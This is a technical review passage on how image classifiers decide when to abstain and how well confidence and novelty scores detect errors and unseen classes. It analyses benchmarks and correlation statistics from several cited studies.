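Benchmarks test how well a score ranks predictions, but a user also has to choose a threshold before seeing the correct labels. In Cattelan and Silva's tests on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 was 80.8% accurate on ordinary images and 58.9% accurate at the second of five levels of corruption. Abstaining could restore the original accuracy on corrupted images, with 52.3% of predictions kept using max response and 58.6% using division by the p-norm. But finding the right threshold required correct labels for the corrupted images. A threshold set on ordinary images could give a quite different error rate on corrupted ones, even if the score still ranked them well.

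Wrong labels in the test set matter most when the target error rate is very low. Traub and colleagues traced some of the most confident errors on CIFAR-10 to ambiguous or mislabelled images. If one test label in 200 were wrong and the network confidently gave the correct answer, label mistakes could account for half the errors that a 99% accuracy target allows. The best vision transformer's 47% coverage might then be an underestimate, and the ranking of networks could depend partly on how well they reproduce the labelling mistakes.

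A collection of public networks also cannot establish why some networks rank errors better than others. The networks differ in architecture, training data and many settings, and several often come from the same research group. The comparisons of distilled and undistilled pairs are stronger evidence because they remove most of these differences. Even a benchmark with many scores cannot rule out a better score that it did not test. Max response looked nearly unbeatable until researchers rescaled the logits, even though the improved scores use only what the network had already computed.

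### Medical images

Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, using test images from the same sources as the training data. None of the more advanced scores consistently beat the softmax baseline. Kalita and Singh cite another medical benchmark, this one under distribution shift, in which no score was best in every setting.

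On the lymph-node images used by Jaeger and colleagues, the effect of averaging dropout passes instead of using a single pass depended on which hospitals the tissue came from. On tissue from familiar hospitals, averaging improved the vision transformer's AURC from 0.00009 to 0.00005, and both versions made almost no undetected errors. On tissue from other hospitals, it worsened AURC from 0.063 to 0.304, so a test at the original hospitals would have favoured the version that did much worse elsewhere.

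The mix of diseases can also change between training and testing. Kalita and Singh used a set of retinal scans in which 47% of the training images were normal and only 8% showed drusen, which are deposits under the retina. In the test set, each of the four classes made up a quarter of the images. One of their networks recognized only 12% of the drusen cases. Max response had an average AUROC of 0.778 across the four convolutional networks on the scans, compared with at least 0.883 on the three sets of ordinary photographs. The consistency check had a lower AUROC, 0.693, because many wrong labels stayed the same when the images changed slightly.

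If the new class frequencies are known, a simple correction is to add ln(new frequency / training frequency) to each class's logit. For these scans, this multiplies the odds of drusen against normal by 0.472/0.080, or 5.9. If a network gave a scan a probability of 0.7 for normal and 0.3 for drusen, the corrected probabilities would be 0.28 and 0.72, which would change both the label and its max response. Across the networks that Kalita and Singh corrected, the share of drusen cases recognized rose from 14% to 53%. They knew the test frequencies exactly, but a clinic would usually have to estimate them from its unlabelled scans.

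## Tests with classes absent from training

When an image belongs to a class absent from training, none of the labels the network can give is correct, so a classifier that can abstain should reject the image whatever label it predicts. Results differ on which score best identifies such images, in large part because experiments use different novel images.

### Where the novel images come from

The easiest way to get images from absent classes is to use another dataset. Ji and colleagues, for example, showed street house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10. Researchers can also train on perhaps two thirds of a dataset's classes and test on the rest, which keeps the camera, resolution and framing the same. For networks trained on the usual thousand ImageNet classes, they can choose new classes from ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, including those thousand.

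House numbers differ from photographs of animals and vehicles in background, sharpness and composition as well as in class. A score that reacts only to these differences in style will do very well on house numbers but may miss an unfamiliar animal photographed in the usual way. In *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, Xia and Bouganis (2024) report results that show how large this effect can be. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on ten sets of novel images. One set contains other ImageNet classes that closely resemble the training classes, as a cricket resembles a grasshopper, and another contains random noise.

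The table gives AUROCs for separating each kind of bad input from correctly labelled familiar images. Energy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, so unlike max response, it depends on their general level. ViM combines energy with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which the training features vary most.

| Score | Similar ImageNet classes | iNaturalist species | Textures | Noise | Average of ten novel sets | Wrong labels on familiar classes |
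|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max response | 0.856 | 0.942 | 0.929 | 0.893 | 0.915 | 0.904 |
| Entropy | 0.859 | 0.949 | 0.938 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.901 |
| Energy | 0.820 | 0.941 | 0.954 | 0.949 | 0.927 | 0.821 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.683 | 0.849 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.902 | 0.686 |
| ViM | 0.789 | 0.901 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.929 | 0.806 |

Nearest-neighbour distance beats max response by 0.10 on noise but loses to it by 0.17 on the similar classes. Researchers who tested only on noise and textures would therefore recommend the distance, but they would recommend a softmax score if they tested only on similar classes.

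Results for single classes vary even more. *In or Out?* (2023) lists the share of images from each novel class that pass as familiar. On a vision transformer, 79% of images of caracals, a wild cat, passed with max response and 47% with relative Mahalanobis distance. On a ConvNeXt, no gramophone images passed with max response, but 68% did with relative Mahalanobis distance.

Borrowed datasets can also contain classes the network was trained on, in which case the test penalizes a score for accepting an image that the network labelled correctly. Xia and Bouganis left out several popular datasets for this reason. A test set can also favour some networks over others. ImageNet-O consists of images selected because they were hard to detect using max response with a ResNet-50, so ResNet-50 does worse on it than any of the other 524 networks in one large comparison.

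Researchers have not agreed on a boundary between near and far novelty. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured the distance between datasets with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. By this measure, images of house numbers are at a medium distance from CIFAR-10 and far from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* follows a common benchmark, OpenOOD, in which house numbers count as far from CIFAR-100.

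### Eleven levels of difficulty

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, let the tested network determine which classes are hard. They started from ImageNet-21k, removed the familiar thousand classes, and then removed others that might not be truly novel. "Bear" had to go because "brown bear" is a familiar class, and "pool table" because pictures of one usually show the familiar "pool ball" too. They then built the tests as follows:

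1. Take 200 images of each remaining class and reserve 50 of them for testing.
2. Average the network's confidence, usually max response, over the other 150. A high average means that the class is hard to detect.
3. Sort the classes by this average and consider every run of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
4. Choose the runs at the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile. These are levels 0 to 10.

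Each level therefore has 50,000 novel images, the same as the number of familiar validation images. The images used to assign a class to a level are never used in the test, so chance variation in them does not carry over to the test results.

Across 525 networks, AUROC fell as the level rose and was close to chance at level 10. The decline is partly expected, because the levels sort classes by the same confidence that the test evaluates. A network's performance at a given level is more informative than the decline, although two networks at level 5 may face quite different classes. Most novel classes appeared at every level for at least one network, so difficulty depends heavily on the network. A few classes were hard for nearly all networks. Every network labelled more than half of the viceroy butterfly photographs as monarchs, a familiar class that differs from the viceroy by a black line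 on the hindwing.

More accurate networks were generally better at detecting novel classes. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.6 to 0.73 at levels 0 to 8, whereas the same researchers had found almost no correlation for detecting errors on familiar classes. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. In this group, a network's ability to rank its own errors predicted novel-class detection better than accuracy did, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.77.

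Distillation helped most at levels above 3, and pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped most at levels 0 to 3. The benefit of pretraining is hard to interpret because the test's novel classes come from ImageNet-21k. A network that has already learned a class may separate it more easily from the 1,000 familiar classes, even after retraining on only those 1,000.

Galil and colleagues also compared scores, rebuilding the levels for each one. Using the levels built for max response would have put max response at a disadvantage, since those levels contain the classes on which it performs worst. The drawback is that scores compared at the same level are tested on different images.

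Entropy improved on max response for most networks. Monte Carlo dropout, scored by the entropy of the average prediction over 30 passes, also improved on max response, especially at the easier levels. Most of this gain came from using entropy, since dropout improved only slightly on entropy from a single pass. But when the task was to detect errors on familiar classes, the same version of MC dropout lowered AUROC on every network the researchers tried.

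Using the largest logit in place of max response worsened results for most networks, but it improved the best one, the vision transformer ViT-L/32-384, by 10.6%. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature and slightly alters the pixels to make the network more confident. It raised the AUROC of ViT-L/32-384 by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10, but for some other networks it became more harmful as the level rose.

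### How the ranking changes with the network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared many more scores on two architectures. They trained VGG-13, a small convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on the same datasets. They ranked the scores within each test and identified the group that was statistically tied for best. In the novelty tests, they left out misclassified images from known classes, as Jaeger and colleagues recommend.

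For errors on familiar classes, max response and scores related to entropy were among the best on both architectures. For novel classes, the best scores depended on the architecture. On VGG-13, energy and the largest logit did well on novel classes similar to the training classes. As novelty increased, scores that use the arrangement of the features did best, such as the angle between an image's features and the class means. On the vision transformer, the most consistent scores were GradNorm, which combines information from the softmax and the features, and a reconstruction error that measures how poorly the main patterns in the training features describe a new image.

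Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute this to neural collapse. When VGG-13 learned many classes, its features gathered tightly around the class means, so the angle to the nearest mean was informative. The vision transformer kept more of the structure from its earlier training, and its classes were less compact. This explanation is plausible, but the networks also differed in size and training data, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of collapse.

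Their results for MC dropout depended on the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the best AUGRC on ordinary test images was 0.0039 without dropout passes and 0.0045 with 50 passes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it was 0.097 without them and 0.091 with them. Dropout passes also gave a better result on all eight novel datasets for Tiny ImageNet, but on only one of eight for CIFAR-10. Each figure is the best over many scores and training methods, and the winning training method often differed between the results with and without dropout passes, so the comparison does not show how turning on dropout would affect a given network.

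### Narrow domains

CIFAR and ImageNet contain varied photographs, but many classifiers in practical use are applied to only one kind of image. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, tested eight datasets of this narrower kind, including images of colon tissue, satellite images, rocks and yoga poses. They trained on about two thirds of the classes in each dataset and tested on the held-out classes and on images from different domains. The table gives average AUROCs for ResNet-50. Its last row is for the unmodified features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large, varied image collection.

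| Score | Images from other domains | Held-out classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Max response | 0.810 | 0.730 |
| Energy | 0.817 | 0.729 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 0.722 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.912 | 0.724 |
| Mahalanobis distance, DINOv2 features | 0.996 | 0.623 |

Mahalanobis distance was clearly better than max response on images from other domains, but had no advantage on held-out classes. DINOv2's features separated satellite images from chest X-rays almost perfectly, for example, but were poor at separating unfamiliar tissue types from familiar ones. They could be used to filter out photographs uploaded by mistake, but a system that might receive images of a new disease should not rely on them.

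Yang and colleagues attribute the weak results to the information that training discards. If every training image comes from the same satellite, the properties that mark it as a satellite image do not help to tell the classes apart, so the network tends not to retain them. With seven classes, the differences between the class means span at most six directions, although ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. The features of the satellite images effectively spanned only about eight directions. Six of the eight datasets had this pattern. The exceptions were the rocks and the rubbish, whose images vary more within each class.

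Their theorem states that distance and softmax scores both become insensitive to novelty if novel images, like familiar ones, have almost no feature component outside the class directions. The experiments only partly fit this condition. In 28 of 30 runs on the six collapsed datasets, novel images had larger components outside those directions than familiar ones did. Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight to directions outside the class directions, which may be why it beat nearest-neighbour distance on images from other domains.

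To preserve more of the information that ResNet-50 would otherwise discard, Yang and colleagues trained it both to classify images and to predict the parts of DINOv2's features that do not separate the classes. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.912 to 0.956 on other domains and from 0.724 to 0.776 on held-out classes. The method requires retraining, and the network still often fails to detect an unfamiliar class from its own domain.

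Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, found an even larger advantage for distance in a classifier of apple-leaf diseases. A ResNet-18 with five classes had a balanced accuracy of 93.4%, but the AUROC of max response was worse than chance on cars (0.482) and flowers (0.415), and 0.775 on textures. The average angular distance to the five nearest training images reached 0.81 on flowers. Shah's text gives 0.58 for max response on flowers, whereas the results table gives 0.415. Both are well below the result for distance, but they add up to almost 1, so one may have been computed with the sign of the score reversed.

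For most methods, cars were about as hard as flowers, although Shah had expected them to be the easiest set because they look nothing like leaves. How different a class looks to a person is therefore an unreliable guide to how hard it will be for a network.

### When better novelty detection makes abstention worse

A classifier that abstains should reject both images from novel classes and images from familiar classes that it would mislabel. The last column of the table from Xia and Bouganis shows that these goals can conflict. ViM had the best average AUROC on novel images, but it was 0.098 worse than max response at detecting wrong predictions on familiar classes.

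Ordinary novelty tests hide this conflict because they count misclassified familiar images as good inputs. A score can therefore improve on such a test by ranking novel images as less reliable, which also helps abstention, or by ranking misclassified familiar images as more reliable, which harms it. Xia and Bouganis found that on iNaturalist images, energy beat max response only in the second way. It separated novel images from correctly classified ones no better than max response did, but it gave misclassified familiar images confidence closer to that of correctly classified ones.

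The better score can depend on the share of novel inputs. For example, a classifier might label 80 of 100 familiar images correctly. At their chosen thresholds, scores A and B both accept 72 of those correct labels. Score A, which behaves like max response, also accepts 4 of the 20 wrong labels and half of any novel images. Score B, a novelty detector, accepts 12 of the wrong labels but only a tenth of any novel images.

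| Novel images added | Bad labels released by A | Bad labels released by B | Selective risk of A | Selective risk of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12 | 5.3% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 9 | 13 | 11.1% | 15.3% |
| 20 | 14 | 14 | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 50 | 29 | 17 | 28.7% | 19.1% |

B is better at detecting novelty in every row with novel images. It accepts 84% of familiar images and 10% of novel ones, while A accepts 76% and 50%. But A is the better score for abstention until there are 20 novel images per 100 familiar ones (one in six of the total). If releasing a label for a novel image counts as twice as bad as an ordinary error, the two scores perform equally well at 10 novel images per 100 familiar ones.

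The same calculation works with the measured AUROCs, because the AUROC for separating all bad inputs from correct predictions is the average of the AUROCs for familiar errors and for novel images, weighted by how common each is. The ResNet-50 networks mislabelled 19% of familiar images. Using the average over the ten novel sets, ViM overtakes max response only when novel images make up about 58% of all inputs. If all the novel images are noise, the threshold falls to about 15%. If they all come from the similar ImageNet classes, ViM never overtakes max response, which is better at detecting both familiar errors and these novel images.

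Xia and Bouganis found the same pattern when they varied the share of novel images. Max response was best when most errors were on images from familiar classes, and other scores improved relative to it as the novel share grew. Energy and ViM eventually outperformed max response by a wide margin on datasets very different from the training data, but remained worse on more similar ones.

To reduce the conflict, Xia and Bouganis proposed SIRC, which uses a feature score mainly when an image looks unusual. With max response, the uncertainty score is

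s = (1 − p₁) × [1 + exp(−(f − a)/σ)]

where f is a feature score that is higher for familiar images, σ is its standard deviation on familiar data, and a lies three standard deviations below its mean. For an image with an average feature score, the factor in brackets is 1.05, so the ranking stays close to that of max response. The factor is 2 at three standard deviations below the mean and 21 at six.

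With nearest-neighbour distance as the feature score, SIRC kept the AUROC for familiar errors at 0.904 and raised the average for novel images from 0.915 to 0.930. Nearly all the benefit came from images unlike the training data. The AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.956 on noise but stayed at 0.856 on the similar ImageNet classes. Because SIRC multiplies its two parts, it can still accept a very confident prediction when the features are unusual. If max response is 0.9999, a factor of 21 raises the uncertainty score only from 0.0001 to about 0.002. The optimal rule for mixed streams adds the two parts, so it can reject any prediction if the evidence of novelty is strong enough.

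### Two scores with two thresholds

*From Misclassifications to Outliers*, a paper from March 2026, proposes keeping the two tasks separate. The system releases a label only if the image passes a check on its novelty score and the predicted label passes a check on max response. Familiar-looking features therefore cannot offset a low max response, nor can a high max response offset unfamiliar features.

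The table gives AURC, multiplied by 1,000, on test sets that mix familiar and novel images. Lower is better. The networks were a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer, DeiT-B, for ImageNet.

| Scores | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max response alone | 203 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 340 | 465 | 252 | 99 |
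| Mahalanobis distance and max response | 202 | 355 | 226 | 77 |
| Nearest neighbours alone | 221 | 347 | 261 | 103 |
| Nearest neighbours and max response | 197 | 335 | 229 | 79 |

On ImageNet, adding Mahalanobis distance to max response reduced AURC by 21% with far classes and 6% with near ones. On CIFAR-100, nearest-neighbour distance reduced it by 9% with far classes and 3% with near ones. AURC rises with the share of novel inputs, and the far sets probably contain more images, so the higher AURC for far classes on CIFAR-100 does not mean that those images were harder to detect.

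On near classes, adding a novelty score barely improves F1, another measure in the paper. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of released labels that are correct and the share of familiar images that get a correct, released label. In the near-class tests, the best F1 on CIFAR-100 was 67.4% with max response alone and 67.7% with nearest-neighbour distance added, and adding any of the tested novelty scores on ImageNet improved F1 by less than 0.2 percentage points.

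Even these gains are optimistic, because both measures assume the best possible thresholds and the novelty scores were tuned using examples of novel images. A fairer test in the same paper fixed the thresholds in advance, using CIFAR-10 as the novel dataset, then applied them to handwritten digits. The novelty score was ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing the logits. F1 was 24.4% for max response alone, 24.9% for ReAct alone and 26.0% for the two combined.

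The two-score system therefore kept a small advantage of 1.1 percentage points over ReAct alone. With the best thresholds for the digits, it would have reached 31.9%, a further improvement of 5.9 points. A second threshold helps only if users can set it well without knowing what novel images will arrive.

### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that neither softmax scores nor feature distances measure novelty itself, so better versions of either will still fail on some images. They tested this with several experiments.

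For feature distances, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of familiar and novel features. Real detectors don't have labelled novel examples, but even with them the classifier could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as unavoidable for any feature-based score. It shrank with larger networks but was still over 5% on a difficult set of novel ImageNet classes with ViT-G/14, a very large DINOv2 model.

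They also found that Mahalanobis distance uses many irrelevant directions. Keeping only the directions that best separated a given novel dataset raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others, so a user cannot choose them without knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

In the experiments, softmax scores failed on both familiar and novel images. Some familiar ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, which makes the network uncertain although the image is not novel. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the familiar set, the AUROC against novel ImageNet classes was about 0.6. Novel images of striped textures got about the same scores as familiar images. Across 14 networks, over 60% of novel images passed a threshold that 95% of familiar images passed.

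A more accurate model of the familiar data does not necessarily help to detect novel inputs either. Li and colleagues give the example of a single feature that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for familiar inputs and 2 for novel ones. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Ranking them by the feature's value gives 0.921, the best possible result, because a value of −2 is unusual but almost certainly familiar. However, someone who has seen only familiar data cannot know whether novel inputs will tend to lie above or below 0.

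The argument is correct but limited, because a score can measure something other than novelty and still separate novel images from familiar ones well. In the experiments by Xia and Bouganis, max response had an AUROC of 0.856 even on classes chosen for their similarity to the familiar ones. The evidence from held-out classes, difficulty levels and narrow domains supports only the conclusion that we can't rely on getting such a result for a new kind of image.

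The 5% limit is also not strictly irreducible. A nearest-neighbour score can follow a curved boundary, so it can detect differences that a linear classifier misses. The limit applies only to features from the layer before the logits.

Part of the criticism of softmax scores does not apply to abstention. If a photograph shows both a dog and a ball and only one label counts as correct, the network may well choose the wrong one, so a high uncertainty score is useful. Confident labels on novel images remain a problem for both abstention and novelty detection.

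Li and colleagues extend their criticism to Bayesian methods. A posterior narrows as data from familiar classes accumulates, even though novel classes still exist. In their experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made a Bayesian final layer worse at detecting novel images. This result does not carry over directly to MC dropout with a fixed rate, because the spread of its predictions need not shrink with more data. But those predictions are still over the known labels, so the main objection still applies.

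The most direct remedy is to train the network with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognized bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as novel, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Shah got much better results with a sixth class trained on 1,600 varied ImageNet-O images, reaching an AUROC of at least 0.999 on cars, textures and flowers.

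The two results are compatible, because Shah's network could learn to reject anything that did not look like an apple leaf. None of Shah's novel images showed an apple leaf with an unfamiliar disease, so Shah did not test the extra class on the kind of novelty most likely to occur in an orchard.

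## Correlational evidence: do the scores rise with novelty?

Tests with classes absent from training measure how well a score separates novel images from familiar ones. A finer test uses only novel images and checks whether the score rises as their classes become less like anything in the training set. It correlates the score's ranking of the classes with a measure of how novel each class is. Ji and colleagues ran this test on nine scores. Monte Carlo dropout came second, well ahead of entropy and max response, although both separated novel images from familiar ones better than it did.

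### Why researchers correlate ranks

Rank correlation suits this comparison because the scores have different units and abstention uses only their order. Taking the logarithm of a distance would change its ordinary (Pearson) correlation with novelty but not its rank correlation, which replaces each value with its position in the order.

Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation between two sets of positions. Without ties, it equals

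1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two positions. Suppose a person orders five classes from least to most novel for a CIFAR-10 network: wolf, tractor, turtle, rose, bottle. A score orders them tractor, wolf, turtle, bottle, rose. Four classes are one place off, so the sum is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Checking whether a score rises with novelty can reveal differences that a known/unknown test misses. Two scores might separate CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images equally well, yet one might be highest for bottles and the other for wolves, which resemble CIFAR-10's dogs. The first score is easier to trust on new images because it rises as resemblance to the training classes falls. The second may depend on something incidental, such as brightness.

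Psychologists have long used rank correlations to study how well people know when they are right. Their usual measure is Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total, with ties left out. Galil and colleagues give its relation to AUROC:

gamma = 2 × AUROC − 1

The table of ten predictions at the start has an AUROC of 0.762, which corresponds to a gamma of 0.524. A similar conversion can put the novelty correlations into a more familiar form.

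### The check on CIFAR-100 classes

The check began as a set of plots in Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Unreliable Predictions by Shattering a Neural Network*, an early version of the paper behind the controlled experiment. It has these steps:

1. Take a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 and compute an uncertainty score for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images.
2. Rank all the images by that score.
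3. Find the median rank of each class, which has 100 images, and order the 100 classes by it.
4. Mark each class as similar to CIFAR-10 or not. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into twenty superclasses of five, and the similar ones are the carnivores, omnivores and herbivores, mammals, and vehicles.

In the early version, Ji and colleagues coloured the similar classes green and judged by eye that these classes clustered at the reliable end of the ranking, most clearly for the density bound. The later version adds a correlation between novelty and the class ranking. The table gives these correlations, each with a rough 95% interval and an equivalent AUROC, both calculated as explained below.

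| Score | Correlation with novelty | Rough 95% interval | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density bound | 0.511 | 0.35 to 0.64 | 0.82 |
| MC dropout | 0.433 | 0.26 to 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian process | 0.390 | 0.21 to 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Cluster distance | 0.347 | 0.16 to 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Entropy | 0.252 | 0.06 to 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Max response | 0.242 | 0.05 to 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Margin | 0.231 | 0.04 to 0.41 | 0.65 |
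| Class distance | 0.171 | −0.03 to 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Residual flow density | −0.259 | −0.43 to −0.07 | 0.34 |

The paper calls these Spearman correlations in its text and Pearson correlations in its table. The two are identical if the classes enter the calculation as positions from 1 to 100, because novelty has only two values here. Replacing two values with their average ranks only shifts and rescales them, which leaves a correlation unchanged. The two correlations would differ slightly if the Pearson version used the median image ranks, which are not evenly spaced.

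### A ceiling of 0.79

The correlation in this check cannot reach 1, so 0.433 is less modest than it looks. Thirty similar classes can have thirty different ranks but share one novelty label, so no straight line can fit the ranks to the labels perfectly.

The exact ceiling comes from the link with AUROC. Let a be the number of dissimilar classes, b the number of similar ones, and n their total. AUROC is the share of the ab pairs in which the dissimilar class has the higher uncertainty. At an AUROC of 0.5 both groups have the same mean position, and in general their mean positions differ by n × (AUROC − 0.5). The correlation equals this gap times the standard deviation of the yes/no label, √(ab)/n, divided by the standard deviation of the positions, √((n² − 1)/12). The n outside the square roots cancels, which leaves

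r = (AUROC − 0.5) × √(12ab/(n² − 1))

With 70 dissimilar and 30 similar classes, the square root is 1.59, so perfect separation gives a correlation of 0.79. MC dropout's 0.433 is 55% of that maximum and corresponds to an AUROC of 0.77, which means that it ranks a random dissimilar class as less reliable than a random similar one 77% of the time. The density bound does so 82% of the time and entropy 66%.

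The count of 30 is an assumption. It covers large carnivores, large omnivores and herbivores, medium-sized mammals, small mammals and the two vehicle superclasses. If "mammals" also includes aquatic mammals, such as otters and whales, the count would be 35, the ceiling 0.83 and MC dropout's AUROC 0.76. This would have little effect on the interpretation.

### How precise the correlations are

Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), is a standard way to get a confidence interval for a correlation. The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.102 with 100 classes. For MC dropout, z is 0.464, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.265 and 0.663, which convert back to correlations of 0.26 and 0.58. The method assumes roughly bell-shaped distributions, which a yes/no label does not have, so the intervals are only a guide.

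The intervals are wide. The one for class distance includes zero, and those for MC dropout and entropy overlap between 0.26 and 0.43. But the overlap does not show that MC dropout and entropy are equally good, because both correlations use the same hundred classes. If leopards look so much like cats that every score gives them low uncertainty, both correlations shift in the same direction and the difference between them changes little. The right comparison is paired, based on the difference between the two scores on the same classes.

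A paired comparison helps more when the two scores rank the classes similarly. By a standard formula for two correlations that share a variable, MC dropout's lead over entropy is 1.9 standard errors if their class rankings correlate at 0.5, and 4.3 if they correlate at 0.9. Treating the two results as if they came from separate sets of classes gives only 1.4. The density bound's lead over MC dropout is less certain, at 0.9 standard errors if the rankings correlate at 0.5 and 2.0 if they correlate at 0.9. Ji and colleagues do not report how closely the class rankings agree, so neither comparison can be settled from the published figures. They also do not report the spread across random seeds for these correlations, although they do for their AUROCs.

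The evidence is weaker still because Ji and colleagues marked whole superclasses as similar or dissimilar, so the five classes in each always share a label. Classes in the same superclass, such as lions, tigers and leopards, probably have similar scores too, so they are not independent tests. If their median ranks correlate at 0.5, the hundred classes carry about as much information as 100/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 33, independent ones. The interval for MC dropout then widens to between 0.11 and 0.68, and the interval for entropy, from −0.10 to 0.55, includes zero.

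Anyone with the class medians could address both problems by drawing twenty superclasses at random with replacement, computing both correlations on that draw, recording the difference, and repeating this a few thousand times. The spread of the differences would show whether one score's lead holds when the sample of classes changes, but not whether it holds for networks other than this ResNet50.

### Which classes count as similar

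The check is meant to measure degrees of novelty, but it sorts classes into only two groups, similar and dissimilar. A lizard and a bottle both count as dissimilar, although a lizard is surely closer to CIFAR-10's frogs than a bottle is. A bicycle counts as similar because it belongs to a vehicle superclass.

Ji and colleagues noticed that the density bound ranked some of the similar vehicle classes as unreliable, including bicycles, lawn mowers and rockets. They argue that the bound was right about these classes because they do not look like the vehicles in CIFAR-10. This is reasonable, but they made the argument after seeing the result. The correlation also depends heavily on a few labels. If those three classes had the highest median ranks, moving them to the dissimilar group would raise the density bound's correlation from 0.511 to 0.64, a change larger than the gap between the density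 bound and MC dropout. A fair test would fix the labels in advance, or have people who had not seen the ranking assign them. The public code by xu-ji includes the script that draws the plots, so other researchers could try different labels.

A better measure would give each class a degree of novelty. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used CLIP to measure distances between whole datasets, and the same method could measure the distance from each CIFAR-100 class to its nearest CIFAR-10 class. The ceiling would then be close to 1, and lizards could fall between leopards and bottles. However, CLIP's features might resemble those used by some scores more than others, so human ratings would be a useful second measure.

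Even with a good measure of similarity, a correlation would not show what a score responds to. Most of the similar classes are mammals, which have fur and often stand in grass or among trees, while many of the dissimilar classes are household objects, which often appear against a plain background. A score that rose as pictures got plainer could therefore correlate positively without any sensitivity to meaning. The same effect in reverse may explain the negative correlation of the residual flow, which had also failed on house numbers. If smooth images are easy for the flow to model, it would rate bottles as more familiar than leopards. Comparing leopards and bottles photographed against similar backgrounds would help to separate the effect of meaning from that of plainness.

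### Trusting look-alikes is not safe abstention

Any label a CIFAR-10 network gives a CIFAR-100 image is wrong, so a system that abstains should reject both the leopard and the bottle. But to correlate highly with novelty, a score has to give the leopard a lower uncertainty than the bottle, which makes the system more likely to output the label "cat" for the leopard. Ji and colleagues briefly acknowledge this when they write that novel images "(erroneously) characterized as reliable" tended to resemble the training classes.

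Abstention also needs the most improvement on look-alike classes. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, point out that networks are often confident on images from unseen classes, and that existing detectors could not reliably detect unseen classes close to the familiar ones without labelled data resembling them. Their method trains an ensemble using an unlabelled mixture of familiar and novel images.

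A score that correlates better with novelty can still release more wrong labels. Suppose scores A and B release the same share of familiar images. A rejects 80% of the images in every CIFAR-100 class, while B rejects 50% of the images in the 30 similar classes and 90% of those in the 70 others. Only B's rejection rate rises with novelty, but out of 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, A releases 2,000 wrong labels and B releases 2,200.

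This assumes that every wrong label does equal harm, which may not be true. Calling a leopard a cat is arguably a smaller mistake than calling a bottle a cat, and only the first might be acceptable in a wildlife survey. If errors on dissimilar classes do twice as much harm as errors on similar ones, the total harm is 3,400 for A and 2,900 for B. B becomes the better choice once that ratio passes about 1.3. In a clinic, errors on similar classes may do more harm. Mislabeling a rare disease that resembles a harmless one is probably more dangerous than mislabeling a photograph of a shoe, because anyone would notice the error with the shoe.

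### Where the correlation and the detection test disagree

Ji and colleagues tested the same nine scores on separating CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, with the same type of network. From best to worst, the scores were cluster distance, density bound, max response, margin, entropy, MC dropout, Gaussian process, residual flow and class distance. The squared differences in rank between this order and the one in the table above add up to 62, so their rank correlation is 1 − 372/720, or 0.48.

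With only nine scores, a correlation of 0.48 is consistent with anything from a slight negative relation to a strong positive one. Much of that correlation comes from class distance and the residual flow, which did badly on both tests. Among the six scores with a detection AUROC above 0.8, the correlation falls to 0.14, so knowing how well each of these six tracks novelty is almost no help in predicting which will detect novel images best.

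In the clearest case, MC dropout has a higher correlation with novelty than entropy (0.433 against 0.252) but a lower detection AUROC (0.807 against 0.822). Every class has the same number of images, so the detection AUROC is 0.3 times the AUROC on the similar classes plus 0.7 times the AUROC on the dissimilar ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that both scores reach 0.836 on the dissimilar classes, but entropy reaches 0.79 on the similar ones and MC dropout only 0.74. This gives the observed totals of 0.822 for entropy and 0.807 for MC dropout. MC dropout would then follow novelty more closely because it is worse at detecting the similar classes, even though it is no better at detecting the dissimilar ones.

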